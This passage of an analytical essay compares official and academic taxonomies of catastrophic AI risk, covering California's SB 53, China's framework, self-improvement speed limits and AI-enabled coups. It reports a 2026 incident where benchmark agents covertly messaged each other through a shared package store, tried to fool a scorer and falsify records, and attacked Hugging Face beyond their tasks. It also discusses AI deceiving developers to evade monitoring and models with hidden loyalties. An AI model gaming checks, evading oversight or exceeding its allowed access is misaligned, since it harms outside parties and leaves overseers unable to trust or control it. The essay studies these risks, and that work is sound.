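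SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the overview of four sources, co-sponsored SB 1047. That bill already combined weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised models with a damage figure, then $500 million. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature's findings in SB 53 refer to their recommendations. Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of their report, was also in the writing group for both editions of the International Report, but SB 53 contains nothing like the International Report's systemic risks.

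The law adopts one idea from research on deceptive alignment. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. They must report it even if no one has died.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after an agreement to bring it closer to California's law.

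Anthropic's four accidental break-ins of 2026 show how much the official definitions differ. Under the International Report's definitions, they were malfunctions but probably not loss of control, because people could still stop the models. Under the European code, regulators could examine them as signs of two systemic risks, cyber offence and loss of control. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the conduct it covers, but the incidents fell far short of its thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the law defines a risk by what might foreseeably happen.

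### China's framework

China published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 through a national committee on cybersecurity standards, and version 2.0 a year later. The framework guides companies and regulators but isn't a law. Version 2.0 divides risks into three groups, roughly translated as risks inherent in the technology (such as flaws in models and data), risks from its application (such as cyberattacks and misuse), and risks derived from its application (such as effects on employment, the environment and social order). Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it spreads, but gives no number of deaths.

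The first version of China's AI safety framework, from 2024, included among its ethical risks that AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. The framework also warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

The derived risks look much like the International Report's systemic risks, and the two efforts had some contact. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the report's 2025 edition. But the framework's stated purpose is to implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Without a citation or a shared passage, the resemblance could come from common reading, contact in either direction,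 or similar problems leading people to similar answers.

### Harms that belong to a company

The categories and thresholds of these texts differ in ways that raise a question about what official lists can hold.

| Text | Its categories | Threshold of harm |
|---|---|---|
| British discussion paper, 2023 | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control | "Serious, even catastrophic" |
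| International Report, 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | None in general; for loss of control, very hard or impossible to reverse |
| European code, 2025 | Four named systemic risks | Significant impact that can spread at scale |
| SB 53, 2025 | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes; evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
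| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Inherent, application and derived risks | Five grades |

On one view, official lists favor harms that can be measured and assigned to a company, so they neglect the slow and collective routes to catastrophe. On the opposing view, law needs these limits because a company has to know beforehand what it must do, and a court has to be able to decide whether the company did it. For example, an order telling one software company to prevent gradual disempowerment would be unenforceable.

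The critics are right about assignment but less so about measurement. The laws mostly kept risks that begin with an identifiable model, whether or not anyone could estimate them well. Loss of control is among the hardest risks to measure, and Bengio and colleagues call its likelihood, nature and timing unusually ambiguous, yet it appears in every text in the table. Employment is much easier to measure, since governments publish figures every month, but it is not in SB 53 or among the European code's four named risks. An escaped model has a developer, whereas a shrinking labor market results from sensible decisions by thousands of employers.

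Legal necessity doesn't explain every omission, however. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no enforceable duties but still left out competition. The 2026 edition of the International Report made no policy recommendations but still reduced its systemic risks from six to two. Bengio and colleagues justified the shorter list by pointing to other assessments, which is reasonable only if those assessments cover the omitted risks. The concerns they name are rights, fairness, accountability, privacy, bias, the environment and copyright. Passive loss of control is not among them, so it could easily be left out of both the report and the other assessments.

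Law can also deal with harms that have many small causes, and the UK government's comparison with carbon emissions helps show how. No court could say which factory caused a particular flood, but governments can tax or cap every factory's emissions, because tons of carbon are a workable measure of each factory's contribution. A similar rule for AI might limit how many hospitals or banks rely on the same model, or require public offices to keep enough staff who can work without one. Such rules would apply to the users of AI as well as its developers. The limits that defenders cite are therefore mainly limits of laws written for model developers.

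Bengio and colleagues devote a section to *societal resilience*, the ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterward. Failures in one system can spread to others. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Backup systems and trained staff help whether the shock comes from a terrorist, a faulty model or a market. Everyone benefits from them a little, so few companies have reason to pay for them. In the period the 2026 edition covers, the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for research on protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

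## Older routes that were dropped, and those that came back

Governments left out routes to catastrophe that they could not assign to a company. Researchers had been leaving routes out for years before that. Turchin and Denkenberger called risks "orphaned" if they appeared in the literature but not in current discussion. They suspected that some had been dropped because they were less fashionable, and others because of disputes between groups of researchers.

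The frameworks suggest more respectable reasons for dropping a route. It may have seemed unlikely, readers may have seemed unable to do anything about it, or it may have fallen outside a framework's scope. Only the first reason bears on how dangerous the route is, so a route's omission doesn't by itself show that the danger has fallen.

Authors rarely explained their omissions, so the reason often has to be inferred.

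| Older route | What framework authors did with it | Reason they gave | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults; an AI received from outside | Omitted as a category | None | No |
| A mature AI halts or fights itself | Omitted; inner conflict partly merged with conflict between systems | None | No |
| People free an AI for ethical reasons | Merged with other deliberate releases | None | As one motive among several |
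| An AI persuades its keepers | Merged with deception and manipulation | None | In a new form |
| Rapid self-improvement gives one AI a decisive advantage | Demoted | It assumes more than the case for risk needs | 2026, without the lone AI |
| AI helps people develop hazardous technologies | Omitted in 2020 | Outside the research agenda | 2023, as misuse |
| Humanity survives in a badly flawed future | Omitted in 2020 | Hard to define; not "existential" in the ordinary sense | In part |
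| A human group seizes power with AI | Omitted in 2020 and 2022 | Outside the scope | 2023, and more fully in 2025 |

### Stray bits and messages from space

Yampolskiy's "environment" column included cosmic rays, extraterrestrial signals, a random search through possible minds, a copy of an animal's brain, and a future program that runs "junk" DNA as if it were computer code. He did not present these as likely. For example, he called a harmful bit flip highly unlikely and argued only that its probability was not zero.

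His example assumes that a system's friendliness depends on a single bit. Engineers could protect that bit by storing three copies and following the majority. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, the chance that at least two flip is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Today's AI systems have no such bit, because their behavior depends on billions of numbers together. Low probability is therefore a good reason to drop the route, although no framework author gave it. Hendrycks and colleagues reused the word "environmental" for competition between developers.

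Critch and Krueger's decision tree is exhaustive, so it still covers both of Yampolskiy's main examples. A flipped bit that turned a system against humanity would count as unrecognized misalignment, since the developers would not have foreseen it. A program from space would probably count as uncoordinated development, since no team on Earth was responsible for it. For unrecognized misalignment, Critch and Krueger recommend a rigorous science of aligning AI systems and detecting misaligned ones. That might help people notice the flipped bit, but it would not protect the memory chip. An exhaustive framework can thus cover a route without leading anyone to prepare for it.

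Yampolskiy feared a system that pursues the reverse of its goal. This happened on a small scale when an ordinary programming mistake by OpenAI researchers reversed the sign of a reward. The later frameworks do cover such mistakes.

### When a ruling AI breaks down

Turchin and Denkenberger devoted two sections to failures of an AI that already runs the world. Such an AI might introduce a new bug each time it rewrites its code, or lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. A test copy might resist deletion. Robots on distant space missions might rebel because signals from the center take too long to reach them. The AI might also stop acting after concluding, for example, that in an infinite universe nothing it does can change the total amount of value. They cited a small precedent in Eurisko, an early self-improving program that a self-replicating rule brought down.

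Turchin and Denkenberger thought a decentralized AI, built more like the internet, would survive single faults better but be more prone to wars between its parts.

They thought halting at this late stage was improbable and expected the danger to peak earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power. The frameworks gave no reason for leaving this route out, but their purpose suggests one. Nearly all of them were meant to help people avoid losing control, and this route begins after people have lost it. Nobody could repair a system that runs the world and resists interference, so the available precaution is not to hand over control, which is already the advice for many other routes.

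The route does matter to anyone who would welcome rule by a benevolent AI. Critch and Krueger asked whether people could ever build a prepotent system that would run indefinitely as safely as a highly reliable human organization. Late-stage failures are a reason to doubt it, because the system could still fail after running safely for a long time.

Yampolskiy had mentioned conflict inside an AI, in which its modules fight over their separate goals. Critch and Krueger note that one can sometimes usefully view the same collection of units as one system or as several. On the second view, inner conflict is a case of interaction between systems, a subject they give much more attention.

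The best-known recent incident points the other way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One incident cannot show how a world-spanning system would behave, but it suggests that, for now, AI systems that cooperate too well are a more pressing problem than AI systems that come into conflict with one another.

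### Persuading the keepers

The early lists often assumed that a dangerous AI would start out locked in a laboratory and might talk its way out. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that it could warn its operators of an invented disaster that only it could prevent, or provoke a nuclear war so that they would release it in the hope of winning.

A confined AI might not need to escape to cause a catastrophe. They retell an example by the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which people ask such an AI how to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous combination of genes. The AI was looking for the most effective answer to a badly chosen question, with no wish to hurt anyone.

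Later authors split this route in two. They treated an AI deceiving its developers as part of misalignment, and AI persuasion as a danger to the public that comes mostly from people using AI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe governments or companies that use chatbots to learn about users, win their trust, and then send them personalized disinformation through an apparent friend.

No author explained the change, but the spread of commercial AI was probably a major cause. A persuasive system no longer has to win over a guard before it can speak to anyone outside. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, January 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that some AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could influence them. The older scenario has regained some relevance since OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training runs, because people are again guarding an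 isolated system.

The idea that people might release an AI for ethical reasons survived. Yampolskiy had imagined hackers and machine-rights activists who free an AI from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. Hendrycks and colleagues put such people under malicious use, which is odd because their own examples include people who mean no harm. They report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of AI, and that the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that humans should not resist being succeeded by AI. They also expect some users to grow attached to chatbots and demand rights for them.

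The label matters because their remedies are meant for people with bad intentions. Screening customers and limiting access could stop an activist who wants to copy a model, but would do little about a senior developer who sincerely believes that AI should inherit the world. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report at least names ethical conviction as a separate motive, though it does so under malfunctions.

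### Two declared omissions

Critch and Krueger, unusually, listed what they had left out. The first item was *hazardous deliverables*, dangerous technologies that people develop with AI's help. Their examples were nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, all developed without AI. Their introduction treats bioterrorism, nuclear winter and AI as separate ways humanity might destroy itself, and their guide covers only AI. They added that related principles of safe oversight could address hazardous deliverables, so the omission reflected the scope of their research directions, not a low estimate of the danger.

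Turchin and Denkenberger had already included this route, in a column for cases in which the AI is only a tool. It returned to prominence in 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues made it the first hazard in their first category. They open with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Cheaper gene synthesis also makes new pathogens easier to create. By the paper's figures, its price halves about every 15 months and would fall to a sixteenth in five years if that continued.

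AI companies had strong reasons to adopt this version of the route, because a company can test for the dangerous ability, train the model to refuse, and check who is using it. The route had been awkward for researchers studying control over AI, but it suited companies deciding whether to release a model.

The idea came back in a narrower form. If a state laboratory uses AI to invent a new kind of weapon, the weapon is a hazardous deliverable, but the laboratory is not a customer whom a company would screen out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes this possibility, with new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones making a total war worse. Restrictions on public chatbots would not prevent it.

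The second declared omission was *suboptimal futures*, in which people survive but civilization goes badly and permanently wrong. Bostrom distinguishes permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, from flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it but in a dismal form. Critch and Krueger excluded both because they wanted to avoid a debate over what makes a future suboptimal, and because they thought most readers would not expect "existential" to cover futures in which people still exist.

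They also set aside the related question of whether humanity would be extinct if copies of human minds ran on computers after the last biological human had died. They suspected that the answer would not much affect present research.

Some flawed futures have returned to the lists. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe and worry about AI that locks in today's values. They ask readers to imagine powerful AI trained in the 1960s, when many would have seen nothing wrong with moral views that people now reject. Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, is another such future.

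Pleasant but impoverished futures are still mostly missing. Turchin and Denkenberger described an AI that makes people happier, calmer and more alike until they lose love or creativity, and one that protects them so thoroughly that they live like pets. They also imagined two benevolent AIs at war because one cares only about humans and the other about all living things. The Center on Long-Term Risk explicitly leaves out futures that look fine on the surface but lose much of their potential value. This is reasonable because its subject is misuse, but nearly every author has a similar reason for leaving them out. Dystopia was easy to readmit because people agree that tyranny is bad, but they don't agree on how good the future ought to be.

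### Self-improvement and the speed limit

Rapid self-improvement was nearly central to the early lists. Yampolskiy considered growing an AI from a small self-improving "seed" one of the most likely ways to create superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger built their baseline on it. Sotala had already given it less weight by treating an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs design ever better AIs, as one of several ways to gain dangerous power.

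Critch and Krueger chose not to start from superintelligence, because a system could be dangerous without it. Their argument was not a reason to think self-improvement less likely, and they kept a version of it among the capabilities that might make an AI "prepotent", their term for transformative and unstoppable by humans. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues gave automated AI research one paragraph, and developers then added it to the capabilities they test for.

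*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, returned to the center of policy debate in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. In June, the company did not think AI had reached that point but wanted laboratories, including its own, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). That month Amodei also asked for mandatory government tests of models for four risks, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

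By September Amodei had concluded that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, the route had been left alone partly because nobody could do anything useful about it, which was no longer true once models improved.

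In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve later ones, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait for its own models.

Some arithmetic shows what such a wait does. Suppose that building the next model takes 180 days, and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The total is

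180 + 90 + 45 + … < 360 days

however many models follow. That is the mathematical core of the old takeoff story, in which unlimited progress fits into a limited time. Now add a fixed wait of *w* days after each model, during which no work on the next one takes place. The time for *n* models is then at least *n* × *w*, so it grows without limit. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

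Even with a short wait, the process is still very fast. In this example, the first six models take about 354 days without waiting, 438 days with 14-day waits and 894 days with 90-day waits. The real delay would be smaller, because Anthropic's rule restricts only the new model and the company's researchers can keep using older ones. Development time may also not halve with each model as the example assumes, since experiments need computing power that a smarter model cannot supply.

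The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first thought that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he himself wants the car to stop. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would add 84 days in total.

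Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that it could grow longer. He rejects a full stop because he thinks it is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time for the research Amodei wants to do. The rule is useful mostly because it gives lawmakers a specific waiting period that they can lengthen, and until they do, it binds only one company.

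The self-improvement route returned in a somewhat different form. Early writers feared that a single AI would outpace everyone and dominate the world. Amodei sees self-improvement starting across the industry and worries that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, which could happen even if no system ever gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

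The idea of a decisive strategic advantage remains in use, but more authors now apply it to the people who control AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies it to whichever state, company or group controls the strongest AI. Its five catastrophic risks include *catastrophic aligned AGI misuse*, in which a group uses AI that obeys it to dominate the world, and preventive war, in which states attack a rival before it can gain that dominance.

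The paper says its five risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. That is less true of these two, because both depend on the idea that advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, which the paper later questions. The war is harder to rule out, since it requires only that leaders believe the idea.

The early lists included human takeovers. Turchin and Denkenberger described narrow AI that strengthens the secret service of a nuclear superpower, and a world government that wins support by promising to prevent other disasters and then becomes a dictatorship. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategic AI, takes increasingly questionable steps, and becomes the dominant world power while the AI quietly sabotages rival projects. Sotala classes this AI as confined but effectively in control,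 so the scenario only looks like a human takeover.

Two important frameworks then left out this route. The 2020 framework covered only unsurvivable outcomes, which ruled out dictatorship because it leaves people alive. DeepMind's 2022 review excluded scenarios that depend mainly on human decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues brought the route back in 2023 under concentration of power, pointing out that with AI, a totalitarian state would no longer need millions of willing officials to watch and control its population.

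The fullest treatment came in April 2025, when Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this check in three ways:

- *Loyalty to a leader.* A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, lawful or not.
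- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company builds hidden obedience into its models, which armies and ministries then adopt. The models might pass it on when they help to train their successors.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people have sole use of systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Self-improvement makes exclusive access more likely. If one company automated its research before its rivals, a modest lead could become very large, and its executives might control abilities that no government could match. Amodei has acknowledged a version of this danger. In the essay that Axios quotes, he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he finds this "somewhat awkward" as the head of an AI company.

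Most work on misalignment would not help prevent a coup, because it aims to make AI do what its operators intend, and an AI that always does so would be ideal for operators planning one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including the company's own leaders, and to have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no single group can use them unopposed. This is different from releasing the systems to the public, which would also make their abilities available to groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

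## Choosing what to sort by

A framework can leave out a route to catastrophe because of the feature it sorts by. For example, sorting AI disasters by technical fault leaves no category for a dictator whose AI works perfectly, and sorting them by who meant harm makes it hard to place a disaster caused by a market in which nobody did. The frameworks since 2020 have sorted by four kinds of feature, usually more than one at a time.

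| Axis | What one has to find out | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the people or AI systems involved wanted and knew | The accountability tree; the developers' four areas |
| Actor | Who or what brought about the harm | Turchin and Denkenberger's columns; *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Mechanism | How one event led to the next | DeepMind's 2022 grid |
| Outcome | What happened to people | The harm thresholds in laws such as SB 53 |

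A good axis should put every case in exactly one category. It should also be *reliable*, so that two people who classify the same case separately get the same result, and *useful*, so that knowing the category helps people choose a remedy.

Few frameworks pass all four tests. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 documents for the AI Risk Repository and found that many used overlapping categories to cover more risks, while others kept their lists short and left some out.

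Sorting by intent easily covers every case, because somebody either meant the harm or didn't. Sorting by actor does too, as long as there is a category for harms with no single author. Sorting by mechanism is harder to make exhaustive, since nobody can list undiscovered mechanisms. Categories of mechanism also tend to overlap with one another, as do categories of outcome. One disaster can involve a competitive race, a theft and a software fault, and it can both kill people and bring down a government.

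Outcomes are the easiest to agree on, at least after the event. Two investigators can both count 60 deaths while disagreeing about whether the AI, its maker or a criminal was at fault. Before the event, even the outcome may be uncertain. In Critch and Russell's version of the production web, the same early events lead in the worst case to human extinction, and in the best case to people shutting down the automated companies and living through decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine.

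Sorting by outcome is much less useful for prevention. Terrorists, a faulty model and an automated war could each kill ten million people, and stopping one would do little to stop the others. Sorting by mechanism helps most with prevention, because an engineer who knows which training signal caused a system to fail knows what to change. But finding the mechanism takes an investigation, and experts may still dispute the result. Sorting by intent helps separate security problems from training problems, but intent depends on private states of mind, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any.

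### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident shows how hard it can be to establish intent. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the assigned flaw.

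OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they shared a store of software packages, and some found they could leave messages in it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. One was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 scenario describes a model that earns high ratings partly by deceiving its raters.

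METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it or falsify the records, and that search led to the attack. In early accounts, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also described them as stealing the answers.

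The two explanations point to different precautions. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should guard the answers better. If they wanted to fool a scorer because honest success was impossible, OpenAI should also remove impossible tasks. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents already had the flags. But it isn't certain, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

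### Four cases in five frameworks

The table applies five frameworks to the break-in and three other cases. In the first of the three, the production web, companies automate under competitive pressure until humanity dies out. In the second, terrorists steal a company's model and use it to design a virus. In the third, a leader seizes power with AI that obeys orders. The real break-in did far less harm than most of these frameworks require, so the last column covers a hypothetical version of the same events on a catastrophic scale.

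| Framework | Production web | Stolen model | Leader seizing power | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 tree | Uncoordinated development (1a) | Outside its scope, unless the model itself makes the Earth unlivable (then 1b or 1d) | Outside its scope | Unrecognized prepotence (1b) or involuntary deployment (1d) |
| 2022 grid | Specification gaming, through interacting systems | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Misaligned power-seeking, technical cause unknown |
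| 2023 accountability tree | Diffusion of responsibility (Type 1) | Criminal weaponization (Type 5) if the thieves count as creators; otherwise usually Type 2, 3 or 4 | State weaponization (Type 6) if a state built the system; otherwise Type 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Bigger than expected (Type 2), or Type 3 or 4 |
| 2023 four sources | AI race | Malicious use and organizational risks | Malicious use | Rogue AIs and organizational risks |
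| 2025 developer areas | Structural risk | Misuse | Misuse, unless the leader runs the developer | Misalignment |

All five frameworks cover the production web, and four give it labels that describe a danger no single party controls. The 2022 grid differs because it also requires a technical cause, so DeepMind's reviewers had to find a fault in how people trained the systems. Its label fits Christiano's reading of the story as ordinary misalignment better than it fits Critch's.

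Two of the frameworks exclude most cases like the stolen model. DeepMind's team set aside disasters that depend mainly on human decisions, and Critch and Krueger set aside weapons that people make with AI's help. In the accountability tree, the case's place depends on whether the thieves count as creators, a question that Critch and Russell leave open. It falls under two of Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources, one for the attackers and one for the company that failed to protect its model. Only the developer areas put it clearly in one category.

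The two earlier frameworks also exclude a coup in which a leader uses AI to seize power, since people survive it and a human makes the decisive choice. In the accountability tree, a president who orders a government laboratory to build the system falls under state weaponization. If the president instead buys the same system from a company that foresaw no danger, the company is the creator, and the case is classified by what the company expected, even though the president does the same thing with the system. The developer areas have a similar weakness, since a coup by the head of the AI company has no clear place in them.

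The 2020 types differ in what the developer knew. In the break-in, the agents' escape would be an involuntary deployment if OpenAI had recognized that they were dangerous enough to threaten human survival, and a case of unrecognized prepotence if it hadn't.

The incident fits a row of the 2022 grid, because the agents gained access to other people's computers as a means to their goal, but choosing the column requires knowing how they were trained. The cause was specification gaming if training had rewarded cheating, or goal misgeneralization if the training feedback was sound and the agents still learned to care only about passing. METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reported that soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had urged companies to find out what motives drive such behavior and how training produces them.

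The accountability tree is hard to apply because it is unclear which technology to classify. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it didn't intend to release. The company probably expected no major impact on society from the prototype, so classifying only that gives Type 2, which includes lab leaks. But it plainly expected a major impact from its AI in general, and classifying that gives Type 3 or 4.

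The case again gets two labels under the four sources, because both the agents and the company contributed. OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails for the test, as Willison pointed out, and the company's shared package store let the agents communicate. The case counts as misalignment under the developer areas, because METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

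The break-in could also be called structural. If one of the 700 agents had refused to take part, the attack would probably still have gone ahead. But OpenAI ran all of them and could have prevented the attack on its own by isolating them properly. The result of the test for structural risk therefore depends on whether one imagines changing what one agent did or what the company did.

Better evidence would settle the technical cause of the break-in and what OpenAI knew, but not most of the other disagreements, which come from differences in scope and uncertainty about whose conduct to classify. Two careful people who knew all the facts could still choose different categories unless the framework included a rule for choosing.

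### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues' repository combines several axes instead of choosing one. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain it and copied its entries as closely as possible from the original documents. In the March 2026 version, they classified 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause.

| Question | Shares of the classified entries |
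|---|---|
| Entity: what caused the risk? | AI 42%; humans 38%; other 20% |
| Intent: was it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; other 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; other 25% |

Slattery and colleagues did not classify 245 entries by cause, many of which were too vague and some of which were not really risks. With these included, about 40 percent of the collection has no clear classification by intent.

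Slattery and colleagues turned Yampolskiy's grid into these questions by keeping its two stages and splitting "cause" into two questions, one about whether the danger came from inside or outside the AI and one about intent. "Cause" proved too broad when they tried this on real entries, so they asked about the actor instead. They later changed "actor" to "entity" after a reviewer objected that guns kill people but are not actors.

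The coders gradually eliminated Yampolskiy's "environment" column. They found that they used it whenever an entry had no actor, so they moved it from intent to actor, and then merged it into "other". This made the scheme simpler, but "other" now includes both environmental causes, such as cosmic rays, and vaguely worded entries.

Slattery and colleagues also changed how they classify an AI that acts on its own. At first they translated Yampolskiy's "independently" column as unintentional, since no human meant the harm. Under their final definition, an AI can intend a harm if it expects the harm to result from pursuing its goal. Among the entries about AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, 52 percent now count as intentional and 14 percent as unintentional. Critch and Russell would classify many of the same cases by what the AI's creators intended, which could easily give the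 opposite answer even when everyone agrees about the events.

The repository's second classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as a classification of hazards and harms. Many are outcomes, but "malicious actors" is about who acts, and the subdomain on competition between developers is closer to a mechanism. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. AI safety failures were the most common entries that didn't fit it, so they added the last domain to cover them. The summary on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers two subdomains differently from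 the paper. Weapons and cyberattacks are 4.3 on the website but 4.2 in the paper, so citations should give a subdomain's name as well as its number.

More than three quarters of the documents discuss AI system safety, and as many discuss socioeconomic harm. The typical document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues report that just 7 percent cover risks from interactions among many AI systems, and suggest that future frameworks pay more attention to them. The 7 percent figure is probably too low. The five documents with this label all appear to be later additions to the database, and Critch and Russell's taxonomy doesn't have the label, although one of its main stories, the production web, involves such interactions. The subdomain is missing from the early drafts of the classification, so the older documents may never have been fully checked against it.

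The shares measure how often authors raise a risk, not how dangerous it is, so a worry repeated in ten papers counts ten times. They still help show where an axis fails to sort entries clearly. Authors attribute 87 percent of entries on false information to AI and 76 percent of those on weapons and cyberattacks to humans, so the entity question sorts those risks well. For loss of human agency, the subdomain closest to gradual disempowerment, half the entries fall under "other". Entries on the centralization of power divide almost evenly between intentional (35 percent), unintentional (33 percent) and other (31 percent), perhaps because they cover both coups and slowly growing monopolies.

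The July break-in would probably count as caused by AI and intentional. It would probably also count as before deployment, because the repository defines deployment as the point when end users have the product. Fewer than 2 percent of the entries have all three labels.

### What sorting does to the disjunctive argument

The choice of what to sort by also affects the argument that AI is dangerous because many routes lead to catastrophe. Suppose someone gives each of a framework's four categories a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk depends on how the categories relate, as it did with the early lists, and so does the benefit of completely preventing one of them.

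| Relation between the four categories | Total risk | Total after preventing one |
|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 20% | 15% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% |
| All describe the same events | 5% | 0% |

If the four categories are separate, the risk is high and no single remedy removes much of it, but if they describe the same events, the risk is lower and one good remedy is enough. In Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, for example, preventing one model from leaking would remove a disaster that counts under three sources.

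Exclusive categories alone don't justify adding the figures to get 20 percent. Even if every event fits exactly one category, events from different categories can happen one after another. A country could suffer a terrorist attack and then a coup, for example. Adding the figures is safe for human extinction, which can happen only once, provided each figure is the chance that extinction happens by that route. It isn't safe for catastrophes that people survive, because more than one could happen.

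A longer list can also raise the total probability estimate by itself. If someone tends to give each category about 5 percent, splitting "malicious use" into "criminals" and "states" in a list of four categories raises the sum from 20 to 25 percent without any new evidence. This may partly explain why the five named scenarios in the 2021 survey received such similar medians. One way to check for this effect is to estimate the total first and then divide it among the categories.

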